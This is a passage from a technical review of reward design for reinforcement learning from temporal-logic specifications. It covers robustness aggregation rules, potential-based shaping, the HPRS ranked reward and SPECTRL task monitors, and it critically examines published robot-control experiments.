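eventually[0,15] speed > 0.5, and always[0,20] ( height > 0.7 and |angle| < 1 )

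The ant, walker and humanoid had similar formulas with different limits. The swimmer had to move forward and keep three angles below 1 radian. The cheetah had no safety requirement, only "eventually[0,10] speed > 0.1".

At each step, the reward was the score of the most recent stretch of the run. Singh and Saha trained one controller for each robot and rule, then ran it 100 times from different random seeds. In the table, the first number is the average distance in metres, and the second is how many of the 100 runs had no safety violation.

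| Robot | Minimum | AGM | Log-sum-exp | Softmax | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 / 99 | 12.7 / 0 | 0.0 / 0 | 14.0 / 100 | 17.3 / 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 / 99 | 40.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 38.6 / 100 | 85.0 / 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 / 99 | −0.1 / 0 | −0.1 / 0 | −4.5 / 94 | 18.7 / 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 / 100 | 0.8 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 0.1 / 3 | 7.2 / 99 |
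| Humanoid | 6.7 / 99 | 18.4 / 100 | 2.3 / 100 | 7.9 / 100 | 26.8 / 100 |

SSS robots went furthest on all six tasks, and on the swimmer no other rule produced useful movement. They were also about as safe as any others, so there was no trade-off between speed and safety here. Control cost, which measures how hard the motors work, didn't reliably indicate quality. The log-sum-exp swimmer had a control cost of 56, against 1,257 for SSS, but it hardly moved. On the hopper, SSS went further than the minimum with a lower control cost, 1,231 against 1,698.

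These differences are large, but their cause is less clear. The cheetah has only one requirement, so masking can't explain why its distance rose from 308 to 542 metres. The most likely cause is the new rule for "eventually". With the maximum, the reward depends on the fastest moment in the window, while SSS rewards something close to the average speed. Gym's own reward also increased with speed. A plain average might have worked as well as SSS, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

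Distance isn't part of the specification either. A hopper that stays upright and often exceeds 0.5 metres per second satisfies the formula, no matter how much faster it goes. Singh and Saha also report the ordinary minimum-based score, averaged over each run. On this score, agents trained on the minimum did slightly better than SSS on the ant (0.32 against 0.30) and humanoid (0.28 against 0.27), and clearly better on the walker (0.71 against 0.59). The safety counts cover only the "always" part of the formula, so there is no figure for how many runs satisfied all of it.

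Agents also had little opportunity to trade one requirement for another. Gym normally ends an episode when the hopper, walker, ant or humanoid falls, so an agent that gives up its balance for speed loses all later rewards. The swimmer's episodes continue after a violation, but its average speed was only about 0.18 metres per second, a margin of 0.08 that could hardly offset a violation of another requirement.

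Some of the competing rules may have been at a disadvantage. Singh and Saha chose μ and η for SSS after trials on the hopper, but took β = 1 and ν = 3 from earlier papers. With β = 1, log-sum-exp can lower the score of "always[0,20]" by log 21, or about 3, while the hopper's safety margins are below 1. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about sharper versions. For AGM, they report a score of −2.01 when the lowest margin was −0.44. The published formula can't give a value that low, so their program may have computed something else.

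The main results first appeared in Singh and Saha (2022), *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*. The journal version adds tests of how sensitive SSS is to its settings.

### Sensitivity to parameters and thresholds

Across the six robots, distance was generally greatest at μ = 0.3 and η = 300, and tended to fall as μ increased. A larger μ brings SSS closer to the minimum, so this trend agrees with the main comparison.

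Longer training helped the swimmer, whose distance rose from 7.2 metres after 1 million steps to 12.7 after 2 million. The cheetah became faster but less reliable. Its average distance rose from 416 metres to 464, but the standard deviation after 2 million steps was 206 because its legs sometimes collided at high speed. The main comparison gave 542 metres rather than 416, and the average margins differ so much, 200 against 12, that the two tests probably used different predicates. Even so, 416 is below the 471 metres of the softmax form. The spreads that Singh and Saha report come from repeated runs of one trained controller, so they don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

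The last test varied the threshold ε in a version of the hopper's formula that required a distance above ε instead of a speed.

| ε | Distance covered | Safe runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0 |

In the runs that collapsed, the hoppers didn't move forward at all. They collected about 3 points under Gym's own reward, against 3,579 with ε = 0.5, so their episodes must have ended almost at once. This doesn't fit Singh and Saha's explanation that a high threshold forces the hopper to jump forward so fast that it falls.

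The sign of the reward is another possible explanation. With the safety margins that Singh and Saha give for the first time step, a hopper that stands upright and has hardly moved earns roughly 0.24 per step at ε = 0.1, −0.08 at ε = 0.5, −0.54 at ε = 1 and −1.59 at ε = 2. When the reward is negative and falling ends the episode, an agent that hasn't yet learned to hop does better by falling immediately. This would be a counterexample to the claim that strict and loose specifications lead to the same behaviour. Soundness wouldn't prevent it, since a sound score is also negative before the hopper has covered the distance.

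### Problems that new arithmetic leaves in place

These rules address only one of the four problems in the previous section, masking, and it returns if the margins are in mismatched units. For the car with margins of 0.5 metres and 20 km/h, SSS and the softmax form both give 0.5, the same as the minimum, because the gap between the margins is so wide. The softmax form is scale-invariant only in the sense that multiplying all margins by the same number multiplies the score by that number, so changing one unit from metres to centimetres still changes the task. AGM requires rescaled signals, and someone has to choose the ranges.

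Replacing minimum and maximum also doesn't make a high average score a sign of reliability. When there is only one margin to combine, every rule here returns that margin, so a policy that often fails but succeeds by large margins can still average a higher score than one that always succeeds narrowly. The agent also still needs memory. The reward in Singh and Saha's experiments depends on up to 20 past steps, but their policy observes only the current state.

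Replacing minimum and maximum most clearly fails to help when requirements conflict. All four rules give the same score if two requirements swap margins, so none of them can treat a collision as worse than a sharp turn. For the car at the sharp bend, which has seven requirements, AGM gives −0.029 for the turn that breaks the steering limit and −0.014 for the collision, so the agent again learns to hit the wall. To prevent this, the reward has to account for each requirement's importance as well as its margin.

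## Can requirements be ranked inside one reward?

A reward can rank requirements by making the credit for a less important one depend on whether the more important ones are met. A car touching a wall would then earn nothing for being near the centre of the track. Berducci and colleagues built HPRS, the ranked reward in the comparison of six rewards, on this idea. But if the car received the full credit at every step, it could do well by waiting somewhere safe and comfortable. HPRS therefore rewards changes in the credit, using a technique called potential-based shaping.

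### Potential-based shaping

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step towards a distant goal and no penalty for steps away from it. The robot can then collect reward indefinitely by walking back and forth. Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early experiments with shaping ran into this problem, with agents repeatedly returning to an area that gave a positive reward when leaving it carried no penalty.

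Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved it with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The number might be higher the closer the robot is to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Progress earns a reward, and going back costs about as much as the progress earned. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward for changes in robustness has the same form, except that their score depends on the run so far.

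Take a robot that moves through states with potentials 0, 2 and 5, with γ = 0.9. The first move earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 and the second earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second reward arrives one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, and the total is 4.05. The middle state has no effect on this total, because its potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a run of N steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

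γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

All policies that start in s₀ have the same Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The same holds for single actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the value of action a in state s after shaping as

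Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in s loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, except a rescaling of the original, changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards therefore has to use this form to be sure of preserving the best policy.

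A wrong potential doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess speeds up learning, and a bad one gives the agent more to correct.

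### How HPRS builds its potential

In HPRS, the designer writes each requirement with one of four operators, and the operator determines the requirement's class. In the table, p is a predicate of the form f(s) ≥ 0.

| Operator | Class | A run satisfies it if |
|---|---|---|
| ensure p | safety | p is true at every step |
| achieve p | target | p is true at some step |
| conquer p | target | p becomes true and stays true until the end |
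| encourage p | comfort | (every run counts as satisfying it) |

For the driving task, the designer would write "ensure the distance to the walls is positive", "achieve a full lap" and five "encourage" requirements for position, speed, steering and smoothness.

Each requirement then gets a score between 0 and 1 for the current state alone, so the agent needs no memory of the run. A safety requirement scores 1 if its predicate is true and 0 if it is false. A target or comfort requirement scores

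1 − min(0, f(s)) / l

where l is the lowest value that f can take, a negative number. The score is 1 whenever the predicate is true and falls to 0 at the worst possible violation. If the minimum comfortable speed is 2 metres per second and the car drives at 1.6, then f is −0.4, l is −2 and the score is 0.8. For the lap, the score is the fraction of the track that the car has covered.

Because the scores are capped at 1, a large margin on one requirement can't make up for a violation of another, whereas it can in a sum of margins. The drawback of the two-valued safety score is that it gives no warning, since a car 2 centimetres from the wall has the same score as a car 2 metres away.

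To get the potential, HPRS multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, and adds up the results. With one safety score S, one target score T and comfort scores C₁, C₂ and so on, this is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + …)

A car that is clear of the walls and halfway round the track, with a single comfort score of 0.8, has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9. If it touches the wall, S and every term become 0, so the potential is 0 however comfortable the ride is.

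The agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is

R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

The base reward R is 1 if the target predicate is true in s′ and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the car violates a safety requirement, achieves the target or runs out of time.

Safety ranks strictly above the rest in this potential, at least when there is only one safety requirement, but the target does not rank strictly above comfort. If the car advances from 50 to 52 percent of the lap and its comfort score stays at 0.8, the potential rises by 0.036. If the comfort score drops to 0.6 during the same advance, the potential falls by 0.068, so the car loses reward even though it moved forward. More comfort requirements make such losses more likely, because each one adds its own term to the potential.

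### What the optimality proof covers

Berducci and colleagues prove that a policy that is best under HPRS is also best under the base reward alone. This is the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping, but it limits what ranking the requirements can achieve. If the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the ranking can affect how the agent learns but not which policies are best. The base reward doesn't contain the ranking. It has no comfort term, and safety affects it only because a collision ends the episode before the car can finish. A car that crashes and a car that parks safely until time runs out therefore both earn 0.

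Suppose one policy finishes the lap in 90 percent of episodes and crashes in the other 10 percent, while a second finishes in 80 percent and parks safely in the other 20 percent. The policy that crashes scores higher on the base reward, averaging 0.9 against 0.8. The same researchers' evaluation measure gives 1 for safety and 0.5 for reaching the target. Before comfort is counted, the first policy averages 1.35 on this measure and the second averages 1.4, so the ranking is reversed.

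The agents in the experiments, however, did not learn under the conditions of the proof. The proof assumes no discounting (γ = 1), but the published settings for the cart-pole, the lunar lander and the two walkers list a discount factor of 0.99. The printed reward uses Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), without the γ that Ng and colleagues put in front of the first term. Grześ names this very expression as one that doesn't in general preserve the best policy when the agent discounts. Over a run of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

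−Ψ(s₀) + (1 − γ) [ Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²Ψ(s_N₋₁) ] + γᴺ⁻¹Ψ(s_N)

The potentials of the intermediate states no longer cancel. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect receives 1 percent of the potential of each state it passes through, so it gains by spending time in states with high potential.

This can outweigh the base reward. If a walker reaches its target at step 300, the base reward of 1 is worth only about 0.05 when discounted to the start of the episode. Keeping the potential higher by 1 from the first step to the last is worth exactly 1. If the program follows the printed formula, an agent in a long episode therefore mostly learns to raise the ranked potential, though that potential includes progress towards the target.

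Even without discounting, shaping can change which behavior earns the most, because the shaping rewards add up to Ψ(s_N) − Ψ(s₀) and the final state s_N depends on what the agent did. For example, if a car finishes the lap with comfort scores adding up to 2, its final potential is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the base reward brings this to 5. Another car runs out of time three-quarters of the way round but satisfies all five comfort requirements in its last state. Its potential is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.5, so it earns more than the car that finished.

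Grześ analysed this problem in 2017 with an example that has two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the last step gives 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent picks the ending with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but found that this only moves the problem to the states just before the end.

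The solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. Without discounting, any constant works if all final states share it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that for finite episodes, the guarantee's only requirement of the potential is that it be zero in terminal states. The HPRS proof doesn't state this condition. In the driving task, a crash meets it automatically because the safety score drops to zero, but a finished lap or a timeout does not.

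*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the final potential is set to zero and the only original reward is for reaching the goal, every run from the same start that misses the goal gets the same total reward. A car that hits the wall at the first bend would get the same total as one that runs out of time just before the finish line. A car that finishes would lose its whole potential on the last step. With a potential of 6 just before the line and a reward of 1 for finishing, that step would give 1 − 6 = −5. The paper leaves the final potentials in place to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

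HPRS could meet the theorem's conditions by adding the missing γ and setting final potentials to zero. But the best policy would then depend only on the base reward, which would again favor finishing with occasional crashes. A designer who wants safety to come first in the best policy has to put that priority into the base reward or enforce safety outside the reward.

### What the comfort requirements change

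To test whether the lowest class, the comfort requirements, has any influence, Berducci and colleagues trained agents on HPRS with and without it. In the driving task, including it improved compliance with four of the five comfort requirements, but compliance with the minimum speed fell. The table gives selected results from the other tasks, as the average share of time each requirement held.

| Task | Comfort requirement | Trained without comfort | Trained with comfort |
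|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, flat | body angle | 33% | 80% |
| Walker, hardcore | body angle | 29% | 70% |
| Following a car | smooth controls | 41% | 78% |
| Following a car | not too far behind | 61% | 90% |
| Following a car | not too close | 85% | 55% |
| Ant | low control effort | 2% | 59% |
| Ant | joints within limits | 1% | 55% |
| Ant | minimum speed | 4% | 0% |
| Humanoid | heading towards the goal | 37% | 65% |
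| Humanoid | upright posture | 35% | 50% |

The gains are largest for the walkers' body angle and the ant's movements. On the lunar lander, both comfort requirements held at least 97 percent of the time with or without comfort training, so there was little to improve. The cart-pole result is odd because the obstacle was supposed to force the pole out of balance, yet the balance requirement held 100 percent of the time in both cases, rounded to the nearest percent. The pole may have to tip only very briefly, or the limit for "balanced" may allow a lot of tilt.

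Berducci and colleagues conclude that comfort requirements had a positive effect in every task, and that HPRS ignores them when they conflict with safety or the target. The first claim is too strong for the two driving tasks, where gains on some comfort requirements came with losses on others. The published ablation doesn't test the second claim directly, because it doesn't report how often the agents trained without comfort requirements stayed safe and reached the target, so readers can't tell whether adding comfort made either less likely.

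The size of the gains also bears on the claim that HPRS leaves the best policy unchanged. If the claim holds and every agent found a best policy, the comfort terms could only have affected the choice between policies with equal base reward. That is possible, since without discounting, a smooth lap and a jerky one earn the same base reward. The gains could also come from incomplete training or from the leftover potential terms, which reward comfort directly. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

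### Trials on model cars

Most results in this field come from simulation, but Berducci and colleagues also tested their driving policies on real F1TENTH cars, which are a tenth of full size. Each car has a laser scanner that covers 270 degrees and reaches 10 metres. Ten times per second, the policy receives a scan, a noisy speed estimate, and recent observations and actions, then sets a target speed and a steering angle.

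The researchers trained the policies entirely in simulation, on copies of tracks in their laboratory. The car that drove alone learned on a narrow 21.25-metre track with tight turns and a 51.65-metre track with long straights, then drove on the real version of the narrow one. The car that had to follow another vehicle trained and drove on a 13.5-metre track. To prepare the policies for differences between simulation and reality, they randomly varied the simulator's settings during training, including the maximum speed (from 3.5 to 4 metres per second) and the strength of the steering response.

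Both policies worked on the real cars. The published evidence is a picture of a full lap and a video of both tasks, with no count of attempts, collisions or completed laps. The researchers credit the comfort requirements with making the transfer possible, because gentle steering and smooth commands are easier for real motors to follow. This is plausible, but they report no real-car trial of a policy trained without comfort requirements or with any of the other five rewards.

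### The earlier version, with rulebooks

HPRS grew out of *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* (Aguilar, Berducci and colleagues, 2021). Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks in 2019 for self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, each with a score for how well a run obeys it. In the original version, the order is lexicographic, so the most important rule on which two runs differ decides which is better, however small the difference. If distance from the wall ranks above comfort, a run that stays a millimetre further from the wall beats a much more comfortable one.

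Aguilar and colleagues found this too restrictive and used a weighted sum instead, in which the weight of each requirement depends on how well the run currently satisfies those above it. HPRS keeps this idea but makes two changes. First, it replaces the raw margins used as weights in the 2021 reward, which can be negative, with scores between 0 and 1. This prevents a problem in the 2021 formula as printed, where the negative margins of two violated safety requirements multiply to a positive weight, so the agent could be rewarded for the target while violating both. Second, HPRS rewards changes in the ranked sum, whereas the 2021 reward gives the agent the sum itself at every step.

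The 2021 experiments compared five rewards on versions of the cart-pole and the lunar lander with obstacles. Each figure comes from 250 episodes, 50 for each of five trained agents. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that were safe, followed by the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

| Reward | Cart-pole | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44 / 44 | 98 / 50 |
| Minimum of all requirements, paid at the end | 0 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
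| Minimum within each class, then ranked | 53 / 0 | 98 / 70 |
| Sum with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 | 93 / 0 | 91 / 6 |
| Ranked | 79 / 59 | 99 / 98 |

The ranked reward was clearly the best at getting agents to the target. Agents trained on the weighted sum tended to stay in the safe area and collect rewards there instead of trying to pass the obstacle, which is the risk of rewarding a state at every step. In the 2025 comparison, a weighted sum brought the cart-pole safely to its target in 78 percent of episodes and the lander in 91 percent. Both studies used the same weights, so the difference in results must come from something else, such as how each requirement is scored.

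It is hard to say what the potential-based form added to the ranking, because neither study trained agents on the same ranked score with and without taking differences. HPRS did better than the 2021 reward on the cart-pole (87 percent against 59) but worse on the lander (91 percent against 98). The HPRS agents also trained for fewer steps (1 million and 1.5 million, against 2 million).

### Who decides the ranking

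The designer decides how the requirements are ranked. In a rulebook, the designer can set the priority between any two requirements. In HPRS, the order of the three classes is fixed, and the designer only chooses an operator for each requirement, which determines its class. This leaves fewer decisions, but they still matter. If the designer writes a speed limit with "ensure", exceeding it even slightly ends the episode, just as a collision does. With "encourage", the car may exceed the limit whenever doing so sufficiently increases the rest of the reward. The designer also sets the thresholds and the lowest value l, which determine how steeply each score falls.

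HPRS does not rank requirements within a class. It adds their scores with equal weight, even when two comfort requirements conflict. Suppose a car at a sharp bend can slow down, which lowers its minimum-speed score from 1 to 0.6 and raises its steering score from 0.3 to 0.9. The sum rises from 1.3 to 1.5, so the potential is higher if the car slows down. If the designer had allowed for steering violations twice as large when choosing l, slowing down would raise the steering score only from 0.65 to 0.95, and the potential would be higher if the car kept up its speed. Within a class, the way scores are scaled and weighted therefore still decides the kind of conflict that the classes were meant to settle.

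The lack of an order is more serious for safety requirements. In the car-following task, hitting the wall and hitting the car in front are both safety violations. Either one ends the episode and lowers the potential by the same amount, so if the car can't avoid both, the reward doesn't favour the less harmful collision. A full-size car might have to choose between hitting a barrier and hitting a pedestrian, and the designer would need to add another class to specify which is worse.

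*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, recommends rulebooks as an alternative to weighted sums. Its evidence comes from planning systems, where rulebooks worked even with only a few critical rules. Berducci and colleagues report good results for up to seven requirements and describe large numbers of conflicting requirements as an open problem. HPRS also allows only one target, and its operators cannot express a requirement to reach one place and then another.

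## How does a composable task language produce a shaped reward?

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduces SPECTRL, a language for tasks with several stages, such as "fly to the bridge, take a photograph there, then fly home". The designer builds a specification from a few constructs, and a compiler turns it into a reward and the memory the agent needs to earn it.

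### Four constructs

SPECTRL specifications are built from predicates with margins. For a robot in a plane, "reach q" is true when the robot is less than 1 unit from the point q, where distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Its margin is 1 minus that distance. "Avoid O" is true outside the region O, and its margin is the distance to O, which is 0 everywhere inside. "And" joins predicates by taking the minimum of their margins, and "or" by taking the maximum, as in STL.

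Four constructs then build specifications out of predicates. In the table, b is a predicate, and φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are specifications.

| Construct | A run satisfies it if | Score of the run |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true at some step | highest margin of b |
| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b is true at every step | smaller of φ's score and the lowest margin of b |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | the run can be cut in two so that the first part satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂ | for each cut, the smaller of the two scores; then the highest of these |
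| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one of them | larger of the two scores |

Brackets determine how long a constraint lasts. In "(achieve reach q ensuring avoid O); achieve reach p", the robot may enter O once it has reached q. In "(achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O", the robot must stay out of O for the entire run.

The language leaves out much of STL. It has no time limits apart from the end of the episode, and it can't express "always eventually". It also has no "and" between whole specifications, so to require visits to A and B in either order, the designer has to write "(A; B) or (B; A)". Visiting three places in any order takes six sequences.

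### From a specification to a task monitor

The compiler produces a task monitor, an automaton that tracks the stage of the task and stores scores in registers. Jothimurugan (2023), in the thesis *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a robot that has to reach q and then p, while avoiding O and keeping some fuel:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)

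Each construct has its own rule for building the monitor. "Achieve" produces two states, "not done" and "done", and a register that stores the margin when the monitor moves from one to the other. A sequence connects the end of the first monitor to the second, and the combined monitor can cross between them only if the first part has a positive score. "Ensuring" adds a register for the lowest margin so far. "Or" merges the two starting states, so the first move out of the merged state selects a branch.

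For the example, this gives four monitor states. In m₁ the robot still has to reach q, in m₂ it has reached q, in m₃ it is on the second part of the task, and in m₄ it has reached p. Registers x₁ and x₂ store the margins at q and p and start at 0. Registers x₃ and x₄ store the smallest distance to O and the lowest fuel level so far. They start at infinity, and the monitor updates them at every step.

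| Move | Allowed when | Register set by the move |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ → m₂ | the robot is within 1 unit of q | x₁ = margin of "reach q" |
| m₂ → m₃ | x₁, x₃ and x₄ are all positive | none |
| m₃ → m₄ | the robot is within 1 unit of p | x₂ = margin of "reach p" |
| m₂ → m₄ | both of the previous two conditions hold | x₂ = margin of "reach p" |
| stay in the same state | always | none |

A run that ends in m₄ scores the minimum of the four registers. Before shaping, a run that ends anywhere else scores −∞.

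The monitor can leave m₂ only if x₃ and x₄ are both positive. If the robot enters O or runs out of fuel on its way to q, x₃ or x₄ drops to zero or below and can't rise again, so the monitor stays in m₂ for the rest of the run. The transition from m₃ to m₄ has no such condition. If the robot enters O on the second leg, the monitor can still reach m₄, and the violation shows up only in the final score.

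The agent observes the monitor state and the registers along with its own position and fuel. Ordinary reward machines have no such registers. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors do, but the agent doesn't observe them.

### Why the policy decides when a subtask is done

The score of a sequence is the best score over all possible cuts, which is known only after the run ends, but the monitor has to move on during the run. Suppose the robot moves along a line with q at 4, p at 0 and O covering everything from 5 upwards. It starts with 9 units of fuel and uses one per unit of distance.

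| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| margin of "reach q" | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 | −2.7 |
| margin of "reach p" | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −3.2 | −1 | 0.7 |
| distance to O | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 4.7 |
| fuel | 9 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The monitor can leave m₁ at step 2 or step 3. If it leaves at step 2, x₁ is 0.5 and the run scores min(0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.5. If it leaves at step 3, x₁ is 0.8 and the run scores 0.7, which matches the formula's score for the completed run. At step 4 the robot is out of range and would have to go back before the monitor could leave m₁.

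The timing can also decide whether the run counts as a success. For example, a robot might reach q, cross a lawn and then follow a path to p. This run satisfies "achieve reach q; (achieve reach p ensuring off the grass)" because the second part can start after the robot has crossed the lawn. A monitor that started the second part as soon as the robot reached q would record a violation.

SPECTRL therefore makes these moves part of the agent's actions, much as STL-RM lets its agent choose when to commit to a rule. The policy has a small neural network for each monitor state. Each network outputs an ordinary action, such as a velocity, and a number for each move out of its monitor state. The monitor then makes the allowed move with the highest number.

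Jothimurugan proves that a run satisfies the specification exactly when some series of monitor moves gives it a positive score. However, the policy has to find those moves. If it never moves the monitor out of m₁, the run is scored as a failure even though the robot visited q and then p.

### The shaped reward

With a score of −∞ for every unfinished run, an agent that has never finished learns nothing from its attempts. SPECTRL gives such runs a finite score instead:

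max α + 2C_u (d − D) + C_l

The first term measures how close the robot came to the next stage. At each step, α is the margin of the condition for leaving the current monitor state, or the largest such margin if there are several ways out. The formula takes the highest α since the robot entered its last monitor state. In m₃, that is the highest margin of "reach p", so a robot that stops 1.5 units from p gets −0.5.

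The second term increases with depth. The depth d of a monitor state is the length of the longest path to it from the start, and D is the greatest depth in the monitor. In the example, m₁ to m₄ have depths 0 to 3, so D = 3. C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α. Since α can vary by at most 2C_u, from −C_u to C_u, one extra level of depth makes up for any difference in closeness.

The offset C_l is lower than the score of every finished run. Adding it to the scores of unfinished runs keeps them all below the scores of finished runs, which do not change.

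With C_u = 2, C_l = 0 and D = 3, the possible scores are:

| Where the run ends | Depth credit | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | −12 | −14 to −10 |
| m₂ | −8 | −10 to −6 |
| m₃ | −4 | −6 to −2 |
| m₄ | does not apply | above 0 |

This is still a single number for the whole run, so the credit assignment problem remains. Jothimurugan trains the policy with augmented random search, which tries random changes to the policy's parameters and moves them in the directions that gave higher totals. It uses only these totals, so it doesn't need a reward at each step. For algorithms that do, such as PPO, *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) suggests giving the whole score at the last step and zero before it.

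Depth measures distance from the start, which isn't always a good guide to how much of the task is left. In the task "(A; B; C) or (D; E)", each letter is a place to reach. A robot that has reached D and is heading for E is at depth 2, with one place left. A robot that has reached only A and is heading for B is also at depth 2, with two places left. If the second robot then reaches B, it is at depth 4 and always scores at least as much as the first, although both have one place left.

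### The order of runs and the average reward

Jothimurugan proves that if one run scores higher than another before shaping, it also scores higher after shaping, and that if two unfinished runs end at different depths, the deeper one's shaped reward is at least as high.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, each policy produces a single run. If the scores keep the runs in the same order, the policies also stay in the same order, so the best policy doesn't change. In a random environment, a policy produces many runs and the agent maximises their average score, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

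Two policies for the robot with q and p show the difference. Suppose the robot can break a constraint only on the way to q. The checkpoint then stops every run with a violation, so all finished runs score above zero and C_l can be 0. With C_u = 2 and D = 3 as before, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| runs that finish, with a score of 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
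| score of the other runs | −10 | −2 |
| average | −3.94 | −0.95 |

The agent prefers Q, even though Q succeeds less often. P's failures could be runs in which the robot reaches q with its fuel at −2 and gets stuck in m₂, for a score of −2 − 8 = −10. Q's failures have the highest score that the bound allows in m₃, which is generous to Q because a positive α means that the robot could already have moved on. If they were instead narrow misses at p, with an α of about 0, they would score about −4 and Q's average would be −1.95, still well above P's.

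The unshaped reward ranks these policies no better, because any policy that ever fails has an average reward of −∞. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem under the conditions given in the previous section, but SPECTRL's shaping isn't potential-based.

A bonus B for every run that satisfies the specification would also keep the order of runs. P would overtake Q once B exceeded 29.9. But if P finished 51 percent of its runs instead of 60, B would have to be about 390, and the designer doesn't know in advance how close two policies will be. As B grows, the other terms matter less and the reward approaches the sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

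If the robot can break a constraint after q, a policy that never succeeds can have a higher average than one that sometimes does. A robot that always cuts through O on its way from q to p finishes with a score of 0, because its distance to O reached 0. A more careful robot goes round O, finishes half its runs with a score of 0.1 and narrowly misses p in the rest. With C_l just below 0, the careful robot averages about −1.95, so the agent learns to cut through. HPRS gives no credit for the target in a state that violates a safety requirement.

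### Seven navigation tasks and a cart-pole

Jothimurugan's main tests use a simulated robot that starts at (5, 0) and has 40 steps. It moves by at most 1 unit per step in each direction, with some random noise. A square obstacle covers the area from 4 to 6 in both directions, and the robot has to avoid it in every task:

1. reach (5, 10)
2. reach (5, 10) with fuel left
3. reach (5, 10), then return to (5, 0)
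4. reach (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10)
5. reach (5, 10), then (5, 0), then (10, 0)
6. the same as task 5, then (10, 10)
7. the same as task 6, then (0, 0).

In the last task, the robot needs more than 36 of its 40 steps, even at full speed and without noise.

SPECTRL was compared with three other methods. The first followed the TLTL method of Li and colleagues in using the quantitative score of the whole specification as the reward, but learned with augmented random search. The second was the constrained cross-entropy method, which samples many policies and moves towards the best of those that respect the constraints. The third was SPECTRL without the shaping for unfinished runs.

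SPECTRL came close to 100 percent success in all five training runs on tasks 1 to 5, and in four out of five on tasks 6 and 7. TLTL did about as well on tasks 1, 3 and 4 in at least some runs, but learned more slowly on tasks 1 and 4. TLTL and constrained cross-entropy both did poorly on tasks 5 to 7, and constrained cross-entropy also got worse when task 2 added the fuel constraint. Without shaping, SPECTRL could learn only if it happened to try a policy that finished the task, which hurt its performance most on the long sequences.

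The published learning curves look steadier than the training was because the curves and their error bars leave out the best and worst of each method's five training runs. On tasks 6 and 7, this presumably removes the run in which SPECTRL failed.

In the cart-pole test, the cart had to move right to 0.5 and then back to 0 while the pole leaned by less than 12 degrees. Over three training runs, SPECTRL learned this faster than TLTL, and constrained cross-entropy didn't learn it.

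These results don't show how much of SPECTRL's advantage comes from its reward, because the TLTL agent also lacked memory. Its single network received only the current state. In task 5, the right move at (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10), which the TLTL agent couldn't tell. Its successes fit this explanation, because those tasks can be solved without memory. In task 3, the robot can go up one side of the obstacle and come down the other, so it can choose its next move from its position alone. In the cart-pole task, the agent can tell from the cart's velocity which way it is already heading.

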